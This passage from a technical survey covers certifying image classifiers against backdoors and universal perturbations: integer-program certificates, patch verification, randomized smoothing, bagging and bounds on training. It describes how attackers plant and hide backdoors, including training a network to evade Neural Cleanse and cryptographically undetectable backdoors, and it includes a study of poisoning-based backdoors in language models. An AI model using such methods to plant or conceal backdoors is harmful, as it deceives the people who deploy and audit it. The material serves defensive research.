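Low certified accuracy can come from loose bounds or from a real weakness. To help distinguish the two, the defender can add the δ returned by the integer program to fresh images and run the network on them. If accuracy hardly falls, the bounds were loose at that δ, though another perturbation might still do harm. If accuracy collapses, the defender has found a working universal perturbation, but this doesn't prove that somebody planted it, because networks trained without a backdoor also have such weaknesses.

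Some published backdoor triggers work mainly by exploiting weaknesses of this kind. Wang and Zhao studied attacks on knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". The attacker publishes a backdoored teacher and hopes that students will inherit the backdoor. Wang and Zhao optimised the trigger for an earlier attack called ADBA and added it to CIFAR-10 images. A clean ResNet-34, with no backdoor planted, assigned 94.41% of the images from other classes to the target class. Planting the backdoor raised this only to 97.64%, and lowered the accuracy on clean images from 90.63% to 73.75%.

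Wang and Zhao found the same pattern in a simplified version of another attack, SCAR, which is meant to stay inactive in the teacher and become active in the student. With a trigger of size 8/255, the success rate in students was below 5%. It exceeded 50% only once the trigger reached 24/255, a size that already raised a clean teacher's average probability for the target class by 88 percentage points. They conclude that SCAR hides an ordinary universal perturbation in the teacher instead of planting a backdoor that students inherit.

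This criticism doesn't apply to every trigger. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the ADBA trigger succeeded on only 1.18% of images without a planted backdoor, so its 90.09% success rate on the backdoored teacher came from planting the backdoor. The attack also reduced the teacher's clean accuracy from 74.09% to 27.34%. Wang and Zhao's own CIFAR-10 trigger, of size 8/255, succeeded on 4.89% of images with a clean network and 99.97% with a backdoored one. A white 5-by-5-pixel patch hardly affected the clean network but succeeded on 98.50% of images with a backdoored one.

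To find out whether someone planted a perturbation, a defender could test it on an independently trained network. A strong effect there would suggest an ordinary universal perturbation, but a weak effect would be inconclusive because even natural universal perturbations transfer only partly between networks.

### Finding the target class

Because the direct test fails for bright patches, Zeng and colleagues also use the certificate in a different way, for a defender who has the suspect training set but no additional clean images. The defender trains ten ResNet-4B networks on this set, using different random seeds and PGD adversarial training at radius 16/255. The defender then computes each network's certified accuracy for each class on 100 images of random noise and averages each class's accuracy over the ten networks.

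Noise has no correct class, so the certified accuracy for a class presumably means the share of noise images that a network provably assigns to that class under any shared perturbation in the ball. Zeng and colleagues tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 with three attacks: BadNets, the "Smooth" attack and an "ℓ2-invisible" attack. In each case the target class stood out for its high certified accuracy, which rose with the share of poisoned images. A high value is therefore the warning sign here, whereas a low value was the warning sign in the test with the faint trigger.

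Their explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely on features that small perturbations can't remove. A strong trigger is one such feature, and it is easier to learn than an object's real appearance. The network would then associate the trigger with the target class so strongly that it would classify even noise as that class.

This is a plausible heuristic, but it provides no guarantee. Each certificate applies to the noise images, and no theorem links a stable label for noise to a backdoor. A clean network must also assign noise to some class and may strongly prefer one. The target was class 0 in all three experiments, so a natural preference for that class could have contributed to the result. The increase with the share of poisoned images is evidence that the trigger matters too. The paper gives no false-alarm rate and no threshold above which a defender should suspect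 a class.

The method may also miss faint triggers. Adversarial training at radius 16/255 trains a network to ignore changes of up to 16 levels, so a trigger of 5 levels could have little effect on the ten networks. Because the defender trains new networks, the procedure examines the data rather than the delivered network, so it can't find a backdoor that an attacker planted by changing the training code or the weights.

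Attackers have defeated other heuristics by optimising against them. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for an unusually small patch that makes a network assign any image to one class. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added a term to the training loss that made their network resistant to the patches Neural Cleanse finds. The detector could no longer distinguish the network from a clean one, although the backdoor still worked on 99.94% of triggered images and clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points. An attacker can't get a false result from a sound certificate in this way, but can easily train a network that no verifier can certify.

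### Triggers outside the ball

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that certified robustness protects only against backdoors that act like universal perturbations. The 5 by 5 patch covers 25 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, but it can change some of them by nearly the full range, so it lies outside any small ℓ∞ ball. Separate certificates for patches use a set of allowed perturbations that fits them better.

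Most patches also overwrite pixels instead of adding to them. Overwriting with a grey value of 128 adds 88 levels to a pixel of value 40 and subtracts 72 from a pixel of value 200, so no single δ describes both changes. An exception is a white pixel placed in the corner of an MNIST image. It replaces a black pixel in almost every image and so adds 255 levels, which makes the change a universal perturbation, though one with the largest possible radius.

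Blending is easier to handle. The rule x′ = αk + (1 − α)x changes each image differently, but it can be rewritten as

x′ = x + v − αx, with v = αk.

The pattern v and the blend ratio α are the same for every image, and both enter linearly. A verifier can therefore use them in place of δ as the shared unknowns in the linear bounds and the integer program. This adds one unknown and requires a limit on α.

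An input-dependent trigger applies a different change δ(x) to each input. In the earlier example with margins 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ, such a trigger can make the network misclassify both inputs, whereas a shared δ can cause at most one error. Only per-sample certificates still apply, as long as every δ(x) lies in the ball, so the user loses the gain from joint analysis.

The accuracy bound A still holds if δ varies between images, as long as the choice of δ doesn't depend on the image. Suppose an attacker draws a fresh δ at random for every image. Accuracy over the population is at least A for each possible δ, so the average accuracy over the attacker's random choices is also at least A.

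Some triggers add no pattern to the image. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe transformations, such as flipping or recolouring the image, and physical triggers, where the network reacts to a real object in the scene. A sticker on a stop sign looks different as distance and lighting change, so it doesn't correspond to one fixed δ.

They also describe semantic triggers, which occur in unmodified inputs. One of their networks classified every film review that mentioned a certain name as positive. These inputs have δ = 0, so the wrong answers are errors on clean data. These errors lower the certified accuracy only in proportion to how often the feature occurs. If one image in 1,000 has the feature, the backdoor can reduce accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so an accuracy bound of 90% or even 99% would not reveal it.

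### Clipping

Even a purely additive trigger can violate the assumption of one shared δ, because pixel values have limits. Software usually clips x + δ, replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 255 with 255. If δ adds 8 to a pixel, a value of 120 rises by 8, 252 rises by only 3, and 255 doesn't change.

A network that uses only one pixel is enough to show that this can make a certificate false. Suppose it outputs "dark" for values below 105 and for values from 254 to 257, and "bright" for all others. No image contains a value above 255, but x + δ can exceed 255, and the network still gives an output. The radius is 8, and the two test images have the values 98, with the correct label "dark", and 252, with the correct label "bright".

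Without clipping, the dark image fails when δ is at least 7, and the bright one fails when δ is between 2 and 5. No δ makes both fail, so a verifier that works with x + δ can certify an accuracy of 1 of 2. With clipping, δ = 8 turns 98 into 106, which the network classifies as bright. It also turns 252 into 260, which clipping reduces to 255, and the network classifies this as dark. Both classifications are wrong, so the true worst-case accuracy is 0 of 2.

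The verifier's proof is correct for x + δ, but it relies on the network's output at a pixel value of 260, which no real image can have. Per-sample certificates don't have this problem because clipping a perturbed pixel can only bring it closer to its original value, so the clipped image is still in the ball around the original one.

Clipping matters most for images with many pixels at the limits of the valid range. The background of an MNIST digit is exactly black, so a negative entry of δ has no effect there after clipping, but it darkens a white stroke at the same position in another image. In knowledge distillation, Wang and Zhao also clip their triggered images to the valid range, so a certificate for x + δ alone doesn't strictly cover their attack.

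The formulas of Zeng and colleagues use x + δ without clipping. The introductory page of their published code gives its scope as universal adversarial perturbations and ℓ∞-bounded backdoors, and doesn't mention clipping either. Anyone applying the results to clipped images should first check how min_correct_with_eps, the function that computes certified accuracy, treats the input.

The repair is to make clipping part of the network. For intensities scaled to run from 0 to 1,

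clip(v) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1).

This layer outputs 0 for negative v, v for values between 0 and 1, and 1 for larger values. A verifier that handles ReLU networks can place it between x + δ and the original network and compute linear bounds in δ as before. The perturbation δ is still the same for all inputs, and the integer program doesn't grow.

The layer can make the linear bounds looser. At radius 8/255, it has no effect on pixels with values from 8 to 247, since they can't leave the valid range. But for a black pixel, the new neuron computes ReLU(δ) with δ between −ε and ε, so it is unstable because its input can be negative or positive. Its upper line is (δ + ε)/2, which is ε/2 too high at δ = 0. On MNIST, this affects most of the 784 pixels. Clipping also makes the perturbations weaker, which can offset the looser bounds, so the certified accuracy could rise or fall.

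### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. A malicious trainer can produce certain networks with one hidden layer that no efficient test can distinguish from honestly trained ones, even with full access to the weights and the training data. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the network. The trainer keeps a secret key and can use it to change any input slightly so that the network misclassifies it.

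The trigger here is a universal perturbation because the trainer adds the same secret vector to every input. The networks have two classes and the vector flips the predicted class, so a network with 95% accuracy on clean inputs has only about 5% under the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues call such backdoors a significant roadblock to certifying robustness, since a network that can be broken on every input may look exactly like a robust one.

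The theorem limits how many robust networks a verifier can certify, but it doesn't make any certificate false. Suppose a sound, efficient verifier certified an accuracy of 50% for one in a hundred honestly trained networks, at a radius large enough to contain the secret vector. Because it is sound, it could never certify the same accuracy for a backdoored network whose accuracy under the trigger is 5%. Running it would therefore be an efficient test that sometimes identifies an honestly trained network, which the theorem rules out. So the verifier must fail to certify this accuracy at this radius for practically all honestly trained networks, including any that are robust.

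The result restricts completeness but does not affect soundness. A verifier with unlimited time could still certify the robust networks and reject the others. The restriction also depends on the radius. Goldwasser and colleagues bound the secret vector's Euclidean length and the number of entries it changes, so a small ℓ∞ ball may not contain it.

The argument also implies that if a sound and efficient verifier can certify a good share of the networks that a training method produces, nobody can plant an undetectable backdoor within the certified radius in such networks. A backdoored network would fail certification, which would distinguish it from the honest ones. Training on provable bounds appears to meet this condition at small radii. For example, the IBP-trained network that Zeng and colleagues tested had a certified accuracy of 95.66% at 16/255.

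Testing with attacks offers no comparable protection. Another version of the backdoor works for any classifier, and no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored network and the original differ, even if it can inspect the weights. Every efficient attack would therefore miss the backdoor. The change in this version depends on the input, so a per-sample certificate would cover it but a shared-perturbation certificate wouldn't.

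An attacker who can only poison data has fewer ways to hide a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors where the secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the network only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training must therefore be able to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with full access to the network and as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule to the same accuracy.

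Kaneko tested this on four language models with sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's model recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on secret weights for all 16 positions, both models stayed near 50%, so the defender's model couldn't learn the rule, but the attack failed too.

This result helps reconstruct a known backdoor but doesn't provide a way to detect an unknown one. The defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which may not be available before an attack. For a fixed additive trigger δ, one example is enough if the defender also has the original input and clipping has not altered the change, because subtracting the original from the triggered input gives δ.

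## Certificates for patch triggers and for poisoned training data

A bright patch lies outside every small ℓ∞ ball, but it covers only a few pixels, so a verifier can let those pixels take any value and hold the rest fixed. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) did this for patches shared by many images before Zeng and colleagues published their certificate for faint perturbations. Other researchers certify the training procedure instead of the trained network, proving that a limited amount of poisoned data can't change the network's predictions.

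### One patch for a set of images

Pham and Sun consider a patch that overwrites a small rectangle at the same position in every image. The defender picks the patch size and a target class, and the attacker may choose any position and any pixel values. The verifier tries to prove that no such patch sends every image in a given set to the target class.

For a 3 by 3 patch at one position, the unknowns are its nine pixel values, which all the images share. Pham and Sun bound the network's outputs by abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that computes with ranges of values instead of single values. They use a variant called DeepPoly, which, like CROWN, encloses every neuron between two linear functions. For each image, they collect the resulting inequalities and add the condition that the target class has the highest score. A solver then looks for patch values that satisfy these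 constraints for all the images at once. If there are none, no patch at this position can make the network classify every image in the set as the target class, because the network's actual values always satisfy the inequalities from the bounds.

Suppose the patch is a single pixel with a value p from 0 to 1. The target class leads by p − 0.6 in one image and by 0.4 − p in another. An attacker can send the first image to the target class with p = 1 and the second with p = 0, but no single value of p works for both, because it would have to be above 0.6 and below 0.4.

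The verifier repeats the check for every possible patch position. A 3 by 3 patch has 676 positions in an MNIST image. If the inequalities have no solution at any position, the set is safe. A solution may be a real trigger or a result of loose bounds, so the verifier tries it on the network. If it doesn't work, the verifier searches for a working patch by numerical optimisation. If that search also fails, the result is "unknown".

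### From sets of images to a success rate

Real triggers rarely work on every image, so Pham and Sun extend the check to triggers with a given success rate θ. If some patch sends a fraction θ of all images to the target class, it works on all of K randomly drawn images with probability at least θᴷ, so the verifier can certify a random set of K images as safe with probability at most 1 − θᴷ. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this limit is 41%. If the verifier certifies random sets of five much more often than that, no patch has a success rate of 90%.

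Pham and Sun use a sequential test, which draws new sets until the evidence is strong enough for an error rate of 1%. For a ReLU network with three hidden layers of ten neurons, the test needed 95 sets for the target digit 0 and 188 for the digit 2. The test's formula implies that all 95 sets were safe for digit 0, and 133 of the 188 for digit 2. (Strictly, the 1% error rate applies to patches with a success rate of at least 90.3%, because the test allows a tolerance of one percentage point around the 41% limit.)

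The sequential test needs so many sets because it has to distinguish a safe rate of 42% from one of 40%. A simpler test would often be enough. If a patch with a 90% success rate existed, the probability that six random sets are all safe would be at most 0.41⁶, or 0.5%. If a tester fixed the number of sets at 95 in advance and found them all safe, that would rule out every patch with a success rate above 54%, with 99% confidence.

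When K is small, sets are seldom safe because a patch that fools a single image is easy to find. But as K grows, the limit 1 − θᴷ approaches 1, and the test needs many more rounds to show that the safe rate is above it.

### Networks and results

All experiments used 3 by 3 patches and networks for MNIST. In the first, Pham and Sun tested 51 networks trained on clean data. Of these, 45 had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, and the other six were larger, including three convolutional networks. Pham and Sun took the first 100 test images and left out those that a network misclassified or already assigned to the target class. They proved the remaining set safe for 455 of the 510 combinations of network and target, including every combination for the six larger networks. The larger networks took between 6 minutes and 4 hours each.

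This guarantee is weak because a set of 100 images counts as safe even if a patch works on 99 of them. It corresponds to the k-UAP claim with r = 1, that no single perturbation breaks all k inputs.

Pham and Sun tested the stronger claim about success rates on only six of the small networks. With K = 5 and θ = 0.9, they certified three networks for all ten target digits and a fourth for nine. The average time per target was 32 minutes for the ReLU network with three layers of ten neurons and 5.7 hours for one with five layers of 50.

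For one of the six networks, which used tanh activation, the search found patches that sent at least 80% of images to the digits 2 and 5. This network had no planted backdoor, and Pham and Sun suggest that the patches are universal adversarial perturbations.

They also trained 45 networks on data in which 20% of the images carried a white 3 by 3 square. The backdoor reached a success rate of 80% in 33 of them, and the search recovered the white square in all 33, taking 50 seconds on average. The test was favourable because the search used only images on which the square was known to work.

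### Patches and faint perturbations

Zeng and colleagues describe their method as the first robustness certificate for universal perturbations. That claim holds only for perturbations in a norm ball, because Pham and Sun had already treated a change shared by many images as a single unknown.

The two certificates cover different attacks. Pham and Sun's covers a white square within a 3 by 3 patch, which is too large a change for a small ℓ∞ ball. Zeng and colleagues' covers a faint pattern across the whole image, which doesn't fit in the patch. Pham and Sun rule out a high success rate for one target class, but a patch that causes errors into several classes could still reduce accuracy severely. Zeng and colleagues bound accuracy, which limits errors of every kind.

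One could combine the methods by replacing δ with the nine patch values in Zeng and colleagues' integer program and solving it once for each position. This would count how many images a single patch can break, instead of only determining whether it can break them all. The population bound would still apply, because its proof doesn't depend on the shape of the set of allowed changes.

With Pham and Sun's method, a defender who doesn't know the trigger's shape can verify a square large enough to cover it, although the bounds become looser as the square grows. The method also handles blended triggers if the defender knows the blend ratio, but it doesn't cover triggers that vary with the image.

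### Randomized smoothing

Certificates for training mostly rely on randomized smoothing, which was developed for perturbed test inputs. It replaces a classifier with a vote. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and outputs the most frequent class. Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, which can change a class's probability only by a limited amount. In the worst case, p_A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) and p_B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ), where ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of δ and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The winner therefore stays the same as long as

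‖δ‖₂ < (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the limit is 0.64. The proof does not use the network's weights, so the method works for networks far too large for linear bounds. The probabilities are estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level.

### Voting over noisy training sets

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, apply the same idea to training. They treat training and prediction as a single function whose inputs are the training set and a test image. RAB adds Gaussian noise to all the training images, trains a network on the result, repeats this N times with fresh noise, and lets the N networks vote. If the attacker has added patterns δ₁, …, δ_r to r training images, the vote is the same as without these patterns when

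√(‖δ₁‖₂² + … + ‖δ_r‖₂²) < (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If all r images carry the same pattern δ, the condition becomes

‖δ‖₂ < σ/(2√r)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With the values above and 25 poisoned images, the pattern can have a length of up to 0.128.

The networks are trained on noisy images, so they do badly on clean ones. RAB therefore adds a noise vector to the test image too. It derives the vector from a hash of each network's weights, which keeps the noise fixed for that network. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding this noise raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

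The guarantee is that networks trained with the patterns and networks trained without them give the same vote on a triggered image, so the attacker gained nothing by planting the patterns. The answer can still be wrong, since the trigger may also fool networks trained without the patterns. The condition also covers only changes to the images, so wrong labels in the training data remain in both cases.

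Weber and colleagues trained 1,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNette. They tested triggers of Euclidean length 0.1 at 99.9% confidence. All figures in the table are percentages. The last two columns cover only triggered images that fool an ordinarily trained network, so they aren't comparable with certified accuracies over all images.

| Data set and trigger | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, RAB | Accuracy under trigger, RAB | Certified accuracy, RAB |
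|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one pixel | 92.7 | 92.6 | 41.2 | 23.5 |
| MNIST, four pixels | 92.7 | 92.6 | 40.7 | 24.1 |
| MNIST, blended | 92.9 | 92.6 | 39.6 | 23.1 |
| CIFAR-10, one pixel | 59.9 | 56.7 | 42.9 | 24.5 |
| CIFAR-10, four pixels | 59.4 | 56.8 | 42.8 | 24.1 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 60.5 | 56.8 | 42.8 | 24.1 |
| ImageNette, one pixel | 93.0 | 91.6 | 38.6 | 15.9 |
| ImageNette, four pixels | 93.7 | 91.5 | 38.4 | 12.6 |
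| ImageNette, blended | 94.8 | 91.8 | 29.9 | 9.2 |

RAB reduces clean accuracy only slightly and can handle a ResNet-18 on high-resolution images, which the deterministic verifiers cannot. But the triggers it certifies against are very faint. A trigger of length 0.1 can change a single pixel by about 25 intensity levels, or all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by less than one level each. The networks also started from pretrained weights and learned from only 0.1% of the data for MNIST and CIFAR-10 (60 and 50 images) and 1% for ImageNette. The guarantee does not cover a backdoor in the pretrained weights.

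The number of networks limits what RAB can certify. Even if all 1,000 networks agree, the sample only shows that p_A is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, this is enough to certify against a pattern of length 0.1 in about 150 training images, or a fully white pixel in one. The faint trigger that Zeng and colleagues planted has a length of 0.55 if it changes every pixel by the full 5 levels. RAB could certify against that trigger in about five images, but Zeng and colleagues put it in 20% of the training data.

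### Flipping pixels and drawing small samples

In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) randomly change pixel values and labels across the training data and the test image instead of adding Gaussian noise. Their certificate covers attacks that alter up to a given total number of pixels and labels. They trained 10,000 small networks on the same 100 black-and-white images of the digits 1 and 7, with different random changes for each network. This certified 36% of test images against two alterations in total. Wang and colleagues conclude that smoothing can work in principle but that existing versions have limited effectiveness.

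*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) adds bagging, which trains each network on a small random sample of the training set. If an attacker has poisoned 1% of the data, a sample of 100 examples has a 37% chance of containing no poisoned ones. BagFlip then randomly flips pixels and labels in the sample, and pixels in the test image. In tests on two MNIST digits, where the attacker could change one pixel per image and had poisoned 1.5% of the training data, BagFlip certified 96.5% of test images and RAB certified none. On two classes of CIFAR-10 with 0.1% of the training data poisoned, BagFlip certified 34.6% and RAB none. On the full CIFAR-10 and on EMBER, a malware data set, BagFlip's certificates against backdoors were almost useless.

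The certificates of Wang and colleagues and of BagFlip are stronger than RAB's in one respect, because they guarantee that a triggered image gets the label that cleanly trained networks would give the same image without the trigger. This guarantee also covers triggers that exploit a natural weakness.

*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) shows that bagging without noise protects against attacks that only poison the training data. When Zhang and colleagues let the attacker completely rewrite 0.13% of the MNIST training images, about 80, bagging certified 90.83% of test images. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) uses a hash function instead of random sampling to split the training set into separate parts. It trains one network on each part, so a poisoned example can affect only one vote. If the leading class is ahead by more than 2r votes, r poisoned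 examples can't change the result.

Most of these certificates treat each test image separately, which lets the attacker pick different poisoned data for every image. In reality, the same training set affects every prediction, just as the same universal perturbation is applied to every image. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses an integer program to compute how many predictions a single poisoned training set can change at once.

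### Deterministic bounds on training

Smoothing and bagging use hundreds or thousands of networks instead of one. *FullCert* (2024) is a deterministic alternative that bounds a single training run. For every weight, it computes an interval containing all the values training could produce under any change the attacker is allowed to make to the data. It carries these intervals through the forward pass, the gradient and the weight update, then starts the next training step from the new intervals. A prediction is certified if it is the same for all weights within the final intervals.

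The intervals tend to grow uncontrollably. Suppose a weight w lies between 0.9 and 1.1, its gradient is also w, and the learning rate is 0.1. The updated weight is w − 0.1w = 0.9w, which lies between 0.81 and 0.99, a narrower range than the original. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of w as unrelated and gives a range from 0.79 to 1.01, which is wider than the original.

*BiCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) prevents this by writing each training step as a mixed integer program. The weights and the inputs they multiply are both uncertain, so the program contains products of two unknowns, which makes it bilinear. A solver finds each weight's exact minimum and maximum after the step. Only these limits carry over to the next step, so some precision is still lost between steps.

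Lorenz and colleagues tested BiCert on Two-Moons, an artificial data set of points in the plane that form two interlocking half circles. The networks had two layers of 20 neurons, and the attacker could move each coordinate of every training point by up to ε. At ε = 0.01, BiCert certified 81.4% of test points, FullCert 71.5%, and a method by Sosnin and colleagues 44.9%. At ε = 0.0001, all three were within 2.3 percentage points, with BiCert slightly behind. The first ten passes through the data took about 4 minutes at the smaller ε and 6.8 hours at the larger one. BiCert assumes that the labels and test input are unchanged, so it doesn't cover a complete backdoor attack. FullCert allows changes to the test input.

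### Choosing between a network and a training procedure

| Method | What it certifies | What the user needs | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Finished network | Labelled sample, radius | Deterministic for the batch, probabilistic for the population | Seconds to minutes per batch |
| Pham and Sun | Finished network | Sample of images, patch size | Deterministic for a set of images, probabilistic for a success rate | Half an hour to several hours per target class on small networks |
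| Weber and colleagues | Training with a vote | Training data, limits on pattern length and number of poisoned images | Probabilistic | 200 to 1,000 trained networks |
| Wang and colleagues | Training with a vote | Training data, limit on altered pixels and labels | Probabilistic | 10,000 trained networks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Training with a vote | Training data, limits on poisoned share and changes per example | Probabilistic | 16 GPU hours for 1,000 MNIST networks |
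| Lorenz and colleagues | One training run | Training data, limit ε on every point | Deterministic | Minutes to hours for a tiny network |

Only the first two methods can help someone who has downloaded a network. The others are for people who train their own networks on data they don't fully trust. Their guarantees also assume that nobody has tampered with the training code, so they don't cover Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack on the code that computes the loss.

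Zeng and colleagues object that smoothing methods need the training data and apply only to some learning algorithms. All four training methods in the table do need the training data, but RAB's theorem assumes nothing about the learning algorithm. In practice, the user has to train with noise and deploy all the networks together as a vote, because the certificate doesn't apply to any single network.

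### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) certifies learning from a continuing stream of data when the attacker can adapt the poisoned examples during training. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers poisoned training data and a perturbed test image in one certificate. It uses results from differential privacy, a field that measures how much a random procedure's output can reveal about any one example in its data. The same measurements bound how much an attacker can change the output, and established methods can combine them across several steps.

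The simplest case combines partitioned training with Gaussian noise on the test image. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen network gives the leading answer on a noisy copy of the test image. With N networks, an attacker who changes R training examples controls at most a share q = R/N of them. For two classes, the paper's formula then guarantees the prediction if

(1 − q)·Φ(Φ⁻¹((p − q)/(1 − q)) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) > 1/2.

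The fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) is the lowest possible share of leading answers among the unaffected networks' answers, and the term ‖δ‖₂/σ accounts for the change to the test image. With N = 100, p = 0.9 and σ = 0.2, the guarantee holds for up to 39 changed training examples if the test image is unchanged. If the attacker can also change the test image by an ℓ₂ distance of 0.1, it holds for up to 30.

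The paper also certifies DP-SGD, a training method that limits each example's gradient and adds noise at every step. The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10. Certifying DP-SGD still requires training many networks, and the noise can reduce accuracy. For R added or removed examples, the verifier must check R + 1 combinations of additions and removals.

Text triggers need a different description because they insert words into a prompt instead of changing numbers at fixed positions. The closest of these experiments to text used a spam filter that Weber and colleagues built from word counts. Because the filter was a nearest-neighbour classifier, they could compute the smoothed vote exactly without training many models. They certified 33% to 42% of the triggered emails that had fooled the ordinary filter. Pham and Sun plan to extend their method to text classification, and the 2026 paper cites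 one smoothing method designed for language tasks.
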